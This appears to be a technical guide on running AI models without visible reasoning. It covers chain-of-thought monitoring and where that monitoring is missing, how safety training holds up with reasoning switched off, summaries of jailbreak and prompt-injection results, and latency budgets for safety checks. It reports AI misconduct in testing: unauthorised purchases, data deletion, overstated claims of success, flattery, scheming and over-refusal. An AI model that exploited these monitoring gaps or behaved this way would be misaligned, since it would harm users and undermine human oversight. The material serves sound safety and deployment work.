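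The exact figure for Astra is uncertain. UK AISI says its estimate may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training. In the September post, Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show where it begins to fail. A direct fit to the short-answer tasks gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The post then added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them, and got about 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks that Astra had saturated gave 9.2 minutes.

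A commenter on the post objected that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on two-hour tasks, and suggested saying only that the horizon is probably above eight minutes. This seems right, because the upper end of the range comes from the imaginary benchmarks, and the lower end depends much less on them.

The same data look much less alarming at a stricter standard, an 80% success rate. Astra reaches that rate on tasks of about one minute by the direct fit and a minute and a half with the imaginary benchmarks, so the disputed assumption hardly matters. A model attempting a hidden plan of ten or twenty minutes would often make mistakes, and some of them would be visible.

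Astra's ability also varies widely between tasks. Without a chain of thought, it scored 77% on competition maths, against 39% for GPT-5.5. On 97 open-ended tasks labelled "strategic scheming", the score rose from 36% to 85%. That rise is more worrying for this argument than any maths score. The Sudoku score barely improved, from 25% to 31%. A single time horizon in minutes is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can work out a particular kind of harm without a chain of thought.

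Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points when the post's testers added 500 meaningless counting tokens to each competition problem. The extra tokens let the model do more computation in parallel, but they contained no reasoning that anyone could read.

The argument is stronger for most fast traffic today than Astra's results suggest. OpenAI says it has no current plans to offer Astra with the "none" setting. Fast traffic is more likely to run on smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna. Luna did worse than GPT-6 Sol in OpenAI's hacking tests and can probably do less without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's card gives no horizon for Luna and, in line with its earlier cards, leaves it out of the tests of how well models can control their own chain of thought. Operators would learn more about ordinary fast traffic from a published horizon for Luna than from another figure for Astra.

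Astra can also run as a fast model. The September post describes tests that ran it at low effort with an instruction to answer immediately. In one set of these tests, the API reported no reasoning tokens in any of about 71,000 samples. A developer whose prompt tells Astra not to deliberate, in order to get faster answers, can therefore end up with traffic that has no chain of thought, perhaps without meaning to.

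The commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* says chain-of-thought monitoring will very likely stop serving its present function within a year. Researchers are already looking for methods to use alongside it. According to *Loss of Oversight*, many experts think that training models to be more forthcoming could become a central part of oversight, although most of this work is at an early stage. In one version, called a confession, a model reports its own misbehaviour. The operator of a fast deployment could request a confession after the answer is sent, which would use more tokens without delaying the user, but the method would depend on the model's honesty.

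*Monitorability Is Trainable* found that extra training could restore much of the monitorability that some models had lost, and could improve it in models that had lost none. This doesn't help when a reply has no chain of thought. But the same training also made activation probes better at predicting safety-related behaviour, and that improvement might carry over to fast modes.

### Harms that need no plan

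Korbak and colleagues concede that some dangerous acts require little reasoning. Such acts account for most of the harms worth worrying about in a fast consumer product.

A model can give a harmful reply without planning it. If someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, the model can wrongly answer "yes" in a single token. It can also reinforce a person's despair or give a confident wrong answer about a gas leak. The text of the reply can still reveal these failures, so a monitor with knowledge of the subject may catch them without any reasoning to read.

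Flattery is harder to catch because it may read like an honest opinion. If a model praises a business plan because the user obviously wants praise, detecting this requires knowing how the model would have answered a neutral question. OpenAI tested a similar case with a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion". A change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the change. Reasoning-only monitoring worked less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol in this test, even when the chains were long. Written reasoning was therefore already unreliable evidence of this kind of influence, so losing it matters less than one might expect. Asking the same question with and without the user's opinion is a more direct test, and it works at any reasoning effort.

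Short wrong actions cause more immediate damage. OpenAI placed its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, designed to provoke mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna, the small model of the previous generation, produced a bad outcome such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak in 19.7% of runs. The rate fell to 7.2% when OpenAI gave the model a policy stating when to stop and ask the user for approval. Unauthorised transactions fell from 33.5% to 5.3%. OpenAI doesn't report the reasoning effort for these runs, so they can't be taken as results for a fast mode. But the product itself can also block a purchase until the user approves it, whether or not the model has written any reasoning.

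Evidence from coding work suggests errors like these are far more common than schemes. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, let Astra take the final turn, and had a monitor grade the results for misaligned behaviour. The monitor flagged 34 tasks (0.063%) at severity 3, which covers actions a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. It flagged none at severity 4, which is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI says misalignment in coding mostly comes from overeagerness and reading the user's instructions too permissively.

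The argument from necessity gives little reassurance about the kind of harm this monitor found, and is most reassuring about a kind it never found. The monitor judged the tasks partly by reading Astra's chain of thought, so it could have missed a plan that Astra never wrote down. A fast deployment leaves no chain of thought to read, so nobody could repeat the count there in quite the same way.

### What OpenAI monitors, and what plain chat leaves out

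OpenAI's misalignment monitoring for Astra covers Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API, the newer of its two main developer interfaces. The system reads the chain of thought, the actions and the conversation for signs that Astra is exceeding its instructions, such as moving sensitive data without authorisation. It runs while the agent works and can pause or end the conversation if it finds a potentially severe problem. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the system steps in. That is a particular problem in fast deployments, where a damaging tool call may finish within a second.

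Coverage depends on which API a developer uses. Some Responses API requests carry nothing that links them to earlier ones, so the monitoring system can check each request and send an alert but cannot follow the whole task or pause it automatically. OpenAI does not monitor the older Chat Completions API because Astra cannot reason and use tools there at the same time. If Astra cannot use tools there at all, this exclusion fits OpenAI's commitment to monitor all tool-using work. If Astra can use tools there without reasoning, those calls have neither a chain of thought nor misalignment monitoring. A developer can find out which is true with a single test request.

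For plain chat, which the commitment leaves out, OpenAI has other safeguards, but they look for different things.

| Safeguard | What it looks for | Plain chat with Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment monitoring | Astra exceeding the user's instructions | Outside the stated scope |
| Misuse monitors | Help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks | All conversations |
| "Safety context" | Safety signals that build up across conversations, which OpenAI tests on self-harm and violence | OpenAI doesn't state how much traffic it covers |
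| No monitor named in the card | Flattery, deception and bad advice | Depends mainly on the model's training |

Astra can do less damage without tools, but it can still mislead someone in plain chat. In the replayed coding tasks, the monitor flagged 13.6% of Astra's turns at severity 1 or 2, the milder levels. OpenAI says most misaligned behaviour is of this low severity, such as overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success. A chat model can produce both in a single sentence. The 13.6% comes from coding work, so it can't be applied to chat, but it is high enough to justify measuring the same behaviour there.

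OpenAI describes the new monitoring as a safeguard for Astra. It says GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna use the safeguards described in its GPT-5.6 card, which came out before the new external system. If OpenAI has added nothing since, the two GPT-6 models that developers can run with reasoning switched off lack the new misalignment monitoring, even when they use tools. An operator building a fast agent on either model should ask OpenAI whether the monitoring covers it and, until OpenAI answers, plan to do its own monitoring of the agent's tool calls.

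## Checking whether safety training holds when the model does not think first

A fast deployment has no reasoning to monitor, so it relies more on the model's safety training. But part of that training, deliberative alignment, also depends on written reasoning. The public evidence suggests that a well-trained model still refuses most plainly harmful requests when it answers at once, but that skipping the reasoning weakens its safety more against disguised requests and deliberate attacks. Some open-weight models even give fewer harmful answers with reasoning switched off.

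### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024 as the safety training for its o1 model. Earlier methods used written safety rules only to label training examples, so the model had to infer the rules from large numbers of labelled answers. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives two reasons for the change: inferring rules from examples is inefficient, and models had to respond instantly, with no time to work through borderline cases. The second problem also applies to models running in a fast mode.

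The training has four steps:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It adds the relevant safety rules to the prompt for each of many safety-related requests. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, followed by an answer, and a judge model that can see the rules filters out poor examples.
3. OpenAI deletes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on what is left: the request, the reasoning and the answer. The model learns to recall the rules without being shown them.
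4. In reinforcement learning, the model responds to further requests and the same judge scores the results, which teaches the model to use its chain of thought more effectively.

In OpenAI's example of this result, a user asks in a simple cipher for a payment method the police can't trace and tells the model not to print the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the text letter by letter, identifies the attempt to trick it, refers to the policy on helping with wrongdoing, and refuses.

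OpenAI found that o1 resisted such tricks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while still answering harmless requests. *On Deliberative Alignment*, a commentary on the paper, notes that people had designed the test attacks for models without this training, and that o1 did somewhat better with more computation.

### What stays in the weights

Deliberative alignment trains both the safety rules and the habit of consulting them into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and every reply depends on. Both are therefore still present in a fast mode, but the model no longer works through in writing how the rules apply to the request.

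Let *x* be the request, *c* the chain of thought and *a* the answer. The training adjusts two probabilities:

P(c | x), the chance of writing this reasoning for this request

P(a | x, c), the chance of giving this answer after that reasoning

A fast mode relies on a third distribution, P(a | x, no c), which none of the four steps trains directly. Any safety the fast mode has must carry over from training on the other two or come from separate training on direct answers. A company that sells a "none" setting for reasoning has good reason to do that separate training, but OpenAI's 2024 account describes only training on answers that follow reasoning.

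The cipher example suggests that the spillover will be weakest on disguised requests. To refuse properly, o1 had to decode the message, work out what the user wanted, recall the rule and apply it. A model that answers at once has to do all of this within its fixed stack of layers. Plain requests need no decoding and the rule is obvious, so a fast mode should lose little on them.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

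The best way to test whether safety training holds without reasoning is to run one model on the same requests with reasoning on and then off. The most relevant public results are for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, because *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that the 20-billion-parameter version was trained with deliberative alignment.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested GPT-OSS-20B and three other open-weight models on 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests. They chose hard requests because the models handle standard harmful ones almost perfectly. They ran each request 32 times with reasoning on and 32 times with the reasoning cut to zero length, and recorded whether the model usually refused or complied under each setting.

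That decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Reasoning made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more harmful and harmless requests, and it made the other three models comply with more of both, so no model improved on both types. Switching reasoning off in GPT-OSS-20B therefore makes it refuse fewer harmful requests and answer more harmless ones.

The team also examined when the model reaches its decision. A probe trained on the model's activations at the first reasoning token, before any visible thinking, predicted the final decision with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88% (guessing would give 50%). After the first fifth of the reasoning, new continuations nearly always led to the same decision. In 15% to 34% of the reasoning chains, the text switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of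 those switches had no significant effect on the answer.

This is mildly good news for fast deployments, because if reasoning rarely changes the decision, removing it rarely does harm. However, when a swing in the reasoning did change the answer, it nearly always did so in the direction the text suggested, so reasoning sometimes corrects a bad first judgement. Ri and colleagues tested only open models of moderate size, and they measured refusal and compliance but not deception, privacy or long conversations.

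*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models with reasoning on and off, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B. With reasoning off, GPT-OSS-120B was almost completely safe on three standard sets of harmful requests. Under the strongest attack in the study, none of its responses to one of those sets were unsafe with reasoning on, but 35.2% were with reasoning off. This fits the prediction that turning reasoning off reduces safety only a little on plain requests. The attack required control over the opening words of the model's reply, which a product doesn't have to give its users.

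Anthropic's recent Claude models can answer with or without thinking first, which makes the two modes easy to compare. According to the *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, this small model answers rapidly by default, and users can turn on "extended thinking". The *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports tests in both modes. Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of harmful requests overall, up from 97.27% for Opus 4, with slight improvements in each mode. If Anthropic ran half the tests in each mode, Opus 4.1 failed at most about 2.5% of the tests without extended thinking, even if all its failures occurred in that mode. The tests used single requests, so they provide little evidence about how the model handles persistent attackers.

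Extended thinking can also make Claude overcautious. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, says that the model refuses 0.23% of harmless requests and that extended thinking raises this rate. The effect is in the same direction as in GPT-OSS-20B, though the rate is tiny.

Li and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro responded unsafely to 1.54% of plain harmful requests and Gemini 3 Flash to 0.77%. They give only one rate per model, so a Gemini customer can't tell from these figures how turning the reasoning down would affect safety.

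### When reasoning makes answers worse

Most of the other results comparing thinking on and off are for Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba with a built-in switch for thinking. Thinking usually increases the share of harmful answers these models give. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), and Li and colleagues all tested the 8-billion-parameter version.

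| Test of Qwen3-8B | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Li and colleagues | 8.8% | 11.5% |

With thinking off, the same model's harmful-answer rate ranges from 9% to 35% because the teams used different requests and judges. One study's rate therefore can't be used as a baseline for another, and only the gap within each row is informative. The gap in the top row narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

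The effect also varies with model size, but in no simple pattern. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* found the largest increase in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 31.7% to 40.8%, while *When Models Outthink Their Safety* found its largest increase at 32 billion parameters, from 30.9% to 41.5%. *SafeRBench* (2025) partly conflicts with both. It found that thinking made the mid-sized Qwen3 models safer but made the smallest model and the 235-billion-parameter model riskier. It attributes the largest model's result to a tendency to always help.

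The reasoning can also contain harmful material that the final answer leaves out. Li and colleagues graded the two separately for four models on the SorryBench benchmark. On average, 9.3% of answers were unsafe with thinking off and 10.8% with it on. When they also counted unsafe reasoning, the second figure rose to 16.3%. Most of the apparent increase in unsafe output from thinking was therefore in the reasoning text, which many products never show to users and a fast mode does not produce.

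One of the four models, GLM-4.5-Air, showed the opposite pattern, giving unsafe answers to 14.9% of the SorryBench requests with thinking off and 9.1% with it on.

Training probably explains much of the difference between GPT-OSS and Qwen3. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Qwen3-8B learned to reason by imitating a larger model, without reinforcement learning, whereas GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules (deliberative alignment). Reasoning plausibly protects a model mainly when the developer has trained the reasoning itself to be safe. But the evidence for deliberative alignment comes from a single family of models, so an operator shouldn't guess from a model's training history whether reasoning makes it more or less safe.

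The content of a model's reasoning affects how safely it responds. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) inserted guidance into the thinking of three open reasoning models with weak safety behaviour, and their refusals of unsafe requests rose by more than 40%. A fast mode has no chain of thought to hold such guidance, but developers can still put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions they place before every conversation. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, compared with the API without a system prompt. Developers who use the API have to write those instructions themselves.

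### GPT-5's fast and thinking models

OpenAI's GPT-5 card has an older comparison between a fast model, gpt-5-main, and a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI tested both models and their predecessors, GPT-4o (fast) and o3 (reasoning), with known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

| Subject of the request | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking | GPT-4o | o3 |
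|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 6.6% | 0.5% | 6.3% | 1.5% |
| Violence | 5.2% | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| Abuse, disinformation, hate | 2.2% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Sexual content | 3.3% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

The fast GPT-5 model failed at least six times as often as the reasoning one in every row. Reasoning may not account for the whole gap, because these are different models that may also differ in size, training data and amount of safety training. The older pair shows the same pattern and may differ in the same ways. OpenAI would have to run gpt-5-thinking with its reasoning switched off to find out how much the written reasoning contributes. Later Instant models are even less suitable for the comparison, because from GPT-5.1 onwards they could switch reasoning on themselves.

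Training can make a fast model much less prone to flattery. The card reports that OpenAI graded GPT-5's answers for flattery and used the grade as a reward in training. On OpenAI's test, where lower is better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast model gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040, so the fast model got most of the improvement without reasoning. However, gpt-5-main got worse at following the system prompt when a user's message conflicted with it, which matters to any developer who puts safety instructions there.

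### Training on the safety of the answer

Since GPT-5, OpenAI has used a method called safe completions, which depends less on reasoning. Older refusal training taught models to judge whether a request was harmful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of that approach with two questions about setting off fireworks material from a distance. Both called for the same information, but o3 fully answered the one that sounded technical and refused the one that sounded suspicious.

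Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. For each response, one grader scores helpfulness (*h*) from 0 to 1 and another scores safety (*s*) from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is their product:

r = h × s

With invented scores, a detailed and dangerous answer might earn 1 × 0 = 0, and a flat refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the dangerous specifics and suggests a safer alternative might earn 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Training therefore favours the general explanation.

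Both graders see only the request and the final answer, so a developer could use the same reward to train a model that writes no reasoning. The model also has less need to infer the user's intent, which is difficult in a single pass. However, OpenAI's version still includes reasoning. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI trains the model on chains of thought that refer to the safety rules, much as in deliberative alignment.

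Yuan and colleagues tested only reasoning models. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and by 10 points on malicious ones. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. In biology, 14.7% of them carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But GPT-5 Thinking differs from o3 in many ways besides its safe-completion training. In a controlled experiment with two models that differed only in their safety training, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

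The GPT-5 card has the best evidence for fast models, because OpenAI also gave gpt-5-main safe-completion training. The model handled requests for help with crime significantly better than GPT-4o, which OpenAI credits to that training. It did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI's reviewers considered the failures on sexually exploitative content mild. This suggests that the method can work without reasoning in the area OpenAI designed it for, where the danger depends on how detailed the answer is.

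### Teaching a model to refuse at once

Another approach is to train the fast behaviour directly. *ThinkSafe* (2026) tested a version called DirectRefusal, which trains a model on refusals that follow a fixed piece of thinking, so that it refuses without reasoning about the request. The smallest Qwen3 model then refused 83.6% of harmless requests on a test of over-refusal. The model is very small and the method is crude, but the result shows that a model can learn to refuse without learning which requests it should refuse.

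*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* found that training a model to reason about each request improved its resistance to unfamiliar attacks. The reasoning may not need to be long, since *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a study in which training on simple reasoning gave comparable safety. If that holds more widely, a low reasoning setting that allows a few lines of thought may keep much of the benefit. A more direct test would be to train a fast model on a deliberatively aligned model's answers, with the reasoning removed, and then try attacks that neither model had seen.

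The same question arises for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it serves. In 2025 OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research adapted deliberative alignment to this problem by training versions of two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to recall and reason about principles against covert action. The main reductions in covert behaviour they reported come from models that reasoned first, so they do not establish that the training holds in a fast mode.

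A test with reasoning off would need an extra control. A model might scheme less in this mode because it can't plan well without writing out its reasoning, and testers could mistake this for successful training. They would have to test the model with and without the anti-scheming training, each with reasoning on and off, and check whether the training still makes a difference when reasoning is off.

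### Running an on/off comparison

An operator can run the simpler comparison on any model with a reasoning switch, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If a model always reasons, the operator can use its lowest reasoning setting in place of "off".

1. Keep everything else the same, including the model version, system prompt, tools and length limit. Use the system prompt that the product uses.
2. Confirm that "off" is really off. The reasoning-token count should be zero, but the answers need checking too, because a model may reason in them instead. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B still wrote 4,062 tokens on average for hard maths problems in its "no-think" mode.
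3. Prepare separate sets of plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless requests on sensitive subjects. If the product reads web pages or emails, add a set with malicious instructions hidden in that material. Report each set separately, since good results on plain requests can hide a loss on disguised ones.
4. Run every request several times in both modes. Yuan and colleagues generated four answers per prompt, while Ri and colleagues used 32.
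5. Have a judge grade the answers without knowing which mode produced them. The judge should rate how harmful an answer is as well as whether the model refused, because a good safe completion may look like compliance. Grade the reasoning separately if users can see it.
6. Record empty answers and those blocked by the provider's classifiers in their own categories. OpenAI runs its safety tests on the model without such system-level safeguards, but customers usually can't switch them off. Counting a blocked answer as safe would credit the model with the classifier's work.

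The analysis should compare the modes request by request. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 harmful requests run once in each mode. In 40 cases both answers are unsafe, in 45 only the fast answer is, and in 15 only the reasoned answer is. The unsafe rate is then 8.5% with reasoning off and 5.5% with it on. If *b* and *c* are the two kinds of disagreement and *n* is the number of requests, the difference and its standard error are:

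difference = (b − c) ÷ n = (45 − 15) ÷ 1,000 = 3.0 percentage points

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n ≈ 0.77 percentage points

The 95% range is about 1.5 to 4.5 points, so the loss from switching reasoning off is probably real. If the operator had treated the paired results as two separate samples, the range would have been wider, at 0.8 to 5.2 points. If the operator runs each request several times in each mode, they can average the runs for each mode, then calculate the standard error from the differences between each request's two averages.

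The harmless requests need the same calculation and should be difficult enough to expose over-refusal. *ThinkSafe* reports that its training method cut a combined rate of harmful answers and over-refusals on Qwen3-8B from 19.57% to 4.50%. When Ri and colleagues tested the same method on harder requests, compliance with harmful ones fell from 86.9% to 30.9%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 6.0% to 44.6%.

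The comparison has to be repeated after any further training, even training meant to make the model safer. When Ri and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on STAR-1, a published set of safety-reasoning examples, the model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 26.5% to 71.7%.

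## Setting a latency budget and choosing the checks that fit it

If a model answers less safely with reasoning off, extra checks can make up some of the difference. But every check takes time, and a voice product may have only a tenth of a second to spare. An operator needs to know where the existing delay comes from before choosing checks.

### Where the time goes

For a typed request, the delay has three main parts:

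time to complete answer ≈ network + time to first token + (answer length × time per token)

The time to first token includes any queueing and prompt processing. Most chat products show the answer as the model writes it, so the user's wait ends at the first token. The last term matters mainly when a check has to read the whole answer before the user sees any of it.

Voice adds several steps. In the most common design, one model transcribes the caller's speech, a language model writes a reply, and a third model speaks it. Twilio's *A Guide to Core Latency in AI Voice Agents (Cascaded Edition)* (2025) gives starting figures for a simple system of this kind. (Twilio sells phone and voice services to developers.)

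| Step | Target | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing, and deciding that the caller has finished | 350 ms | 500 ms |
| Language model's first token | 375 ms | 750 ms |
| First audio of the spoken reply | 100 ms | 250 ms |
| Network, buffering and handoffs (the remainder) | about 290 ms | not given |
| Total | 1,115 ms | 1,400 ms |

The three upper limits alone add up to 1,500 ms, so a system that lets every component run to its limit will be too slow.

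Detecting that the caller has finished speaking usually takes longer than transcribing the speech. Simple systems typically wait for about 500 ms of silence, because a shorter wait risks interrupting someone who has only paused to think. Trained detectors can be quicker, but when they are wrong the caller waits much longer.

Published latency figures often leave some of these steps out. *Mouth-to-Ear Response Latency for Conversational Voice Systems* (Nygate, 2026), a draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, lists eight components of latency and warns that a figure for one or two of them doesn't predict the delay a caller experiences. An operator who budgets from a vendor's time to first token will overestimate the time available for safety checks. The draft proposes measuring from the caller's last sound to the first sound of the reply, which an operator can do with test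 calls.

### Budgets for voice, code completion and chat

The target for voice goes back to research on how people take turns in conversation. Stivers and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, compared ten languages and found similar response times in all ten. The average gap between a yes-or-no question and its answer was 208 ms, according to a later review, *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. Averages for individual languages ranged from 7 ms for Japanese to 469 ms for Danish. *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer study of 24 languages that found an average gap of 59 ms.

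People can answer in 200 ms because they plan their reply while the other person is still talking. Finding a word and preparing to say it takes more than 600 ms, according to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, so a person who waited for silence before planning would answer too late. A voice system that waits for the caller to finish before preparing its reply has the same problem.

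Voice developers therefore aim for a delay that callers will tolerate. Soniox's *Voice agent latency budget* sets the limit at 800 ms and adds that people hear a pause of more than about a second as hesitation or a dropped call. NVIDIA's *What end-to-end latency should I target for a conversational voice agent* recommends staying under one second. Stivers and colleagues measured how fast people answer, not how long they will wait, so the 800 ms limit is a vendor's rule of thumb and worth testing on a product's own callers.

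Phone systems often miss the target. Telnyx's *Voice AI Agents Compared on Latency* reports an outside test of five platforms on real calls. The fastest, Telnyx's own, had a median latency of 1,296 ms. Any check that delays the reply puts a system like that further over the target.

Code completion leaves even less time for checks. In a 2024 conference talk, *How GitHub Copilot Serves 400 Million Completion Requests a Day*, Cheney gave an average response time of under 200 ms. *Copilot*, a later GitHub post, says most responses appear in under 400 ms. The launch target for the code editor Zed was a median under 200 ms, with 90% of suggestions inside 500 ms, according to Baseten, a company that hosts AI models. Zed now reports a median of 136 ms and a 90th percentile of 350 ms, which leaves 64 ms within the launch target to check a typical suggestion.

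Text chat allows a longer delay, since people will wait a few seconds while a chat model reasons. MLCommons (2026), an industry group that runs speed benchmarks, requires systems running GPT-OSS to produce the first token within 2 seconds on 99% of requests in its interactive test, and later tokens at 15 ms each. Its server test allows 3 seconds for the first token and 80 ms for each later one. These limits are meant for comparing hardware, but they are a reasonable guide to what the industry considers usable.

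Coding agents leave the most time for checks. In Zed's figures for March 2026, the median turn by an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 took about 50 seconds, so few users would notice another three seconds.

### An 800 ms voice budget with 100 ms left

Suppose a voice product has a budget of 800 ms and already uses 700 ms of it:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Network and buffering | 100 ms |
| Detecting the end of speech and finishing the transcript | 250 ms |
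| Time to first token | 250 ms |
| First audio of the spoken reply | 100 ms |
| Left for safety checks | 100 ms |

A small classifier that takes 30 ms fits easily into a 100 ms budget. A review in which a model writes 300 tokens about how a safety policy applies takes three seconds at 100 tokens a second, which is 30 times the budget. At that speed, the model can write only ten tokens in 100 ms, enough for a verdict but not for any reasoning.

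The operator could also ask whether the limit has to be 800 ms. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), the developer Luke Curley says he would rather wait an extra 200 ms for a voice system to receive an expensive prompt accurately. Curley was writing about lost audio, but an extra 200 ms here would triple the time available for safety checks.

Checking the reply adds more delay than checking the request, because the model has to write the reply first. An 80-token spoken reply takes 0.8 seconds to generate at 100 tokens a second. A classifier that checks the whole reply before the caller hears anything would therefore double the total delay, even if the classifier were instantaneous. The alternative is to check the reply in pieces and stop it midway if necessary.

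### Running a check beside the model

A check on the request need not delay the reply if it runs while the model is working. Let *C* be the time the check takes and *G* the model's time to first token:

check first, then generate: delay = C + G

check and generate together: delay = the larger of C and G

When G is 250 ms, a 200 ms check adds 200 ms of delay in the first arrangement and none in the second. In the voice example, the operator could use a check of up to 350 ms, which is the 250 ms the model needs anyway plus the 100 ms left over. If the check also runs while the first audio is being prepared, the limit rises to 450 ms. That is enough for a much larger classifier but far too little for the three-second review.

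This arrangement has drawbacks. The model wastes some work on requests that the check then blocks. An operator can discard an unspoken sentence but may be unable to undo a payment, so the system has to hold back tool calls until the check finishes. The check also needs computing power at the same time as the model. Twilio warns that two speech models on one machine can slow each other down when their busy periods coincide, and the same could happen when a classifier shares a chip with the main model.

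Newer voice systems make it harder to say when a check can start. According to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time, which avoids the delay of handoffs between separate models. But a text classifier still needs text, and Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, write that parts of OpenAI's safety infrastructure work on separate messages, which a server has to reconstruct from continuous speech. The server keeps the newest message provisional until it is clear who is speaking. Uberti and Malkani don't say whether the safety checks wait for the final version. Any that do may start after the model has begun to reply.

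### Why the slowest 1% matters more than the average

A check's average latency doesn't show how often it runs out of time. Suppose a classifier takes 40 ms on average but more than 100 ms on 1% of requests. The system needs a rule for requests on which the check times out. If it sends the reply anyway, those requests go unchecked, and an attacker may be able to avoid the check deliberately by sending very long prompts. If it holds the reply until the check finishes, every request is checked, but some callers hear silence while they wait. Holding is safer wherever the model could spend money or give dangerous instructions. Under either rule, the operator should log every timeout, because otherwise a request that timed out looks the same as one that passed.

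Running several checks makes timeouts more common. If five independent checks run side by side and each is late on 1% of requests, at least one is late on 4.9% of them.

Callers are also more likely to encounter a delay in a longer conversation. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being delayed, 45% of half-hour calls with 60 spoken replies will include at least one delay (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). Cekura, a company that tests voice agents, considers the latency of the slowest 1% of replies decisive in whether callers start talking over the agent.

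Operators can sometimes shorten the longest delays without changing the model. Red Hat cut gpt-oss-120b's 99th-percentile time to first token from 3.4 seconds to 2.1 seconds just by finding a better configuration for the server software.

A voice product can also cover a delay by saying something like "let me look at that". GPT-Live keeps the conversation going this way while a slower model works, but Uberti and Malkani caution that filler can't hide an arbitrarily slow response. Filler also makes a system look faster than it is, so Nygate's draft requires a second measurement if more than 150 ms of silence follows soon after the first sound.

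### Letting the model think longer

The simplest test-time check is to raise the reasoning effort. The main evidence for it comes from OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which tested o1-preview and o1-mini on tasks with one right answer, such as multiplication. Each prompt included a passage that the model was told to ignore, in which an attacker might try to make it give a chosen answer, such as "42". As the models reasoned for longer, the success rate of many attacks fell towards zero, although OpenAI had not trained the models against them. The same happened with malicious instructions hidden in web pages.

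Longer reasoning also helped against a collection of 35 known jailbreaks, but it did little against an automated attacker that could rephrase harmful requests. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning, often by removing the stated bad intent and asking for general information on the same subject. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this more to ambiguous rules than to weak models, because the answers may not have broken OpenAI's policies.

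They also found that an attacker can persuade a model to think less, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. A fast mode reduces thinking on every request, without any attack. At all but the lowest setting, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5% of requests with the longest reasoning than on typical ones. The model had apparently got stuck in unproductive loops.

Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using.

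| Reasoning level | Attacks found at other levels that also worked here | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

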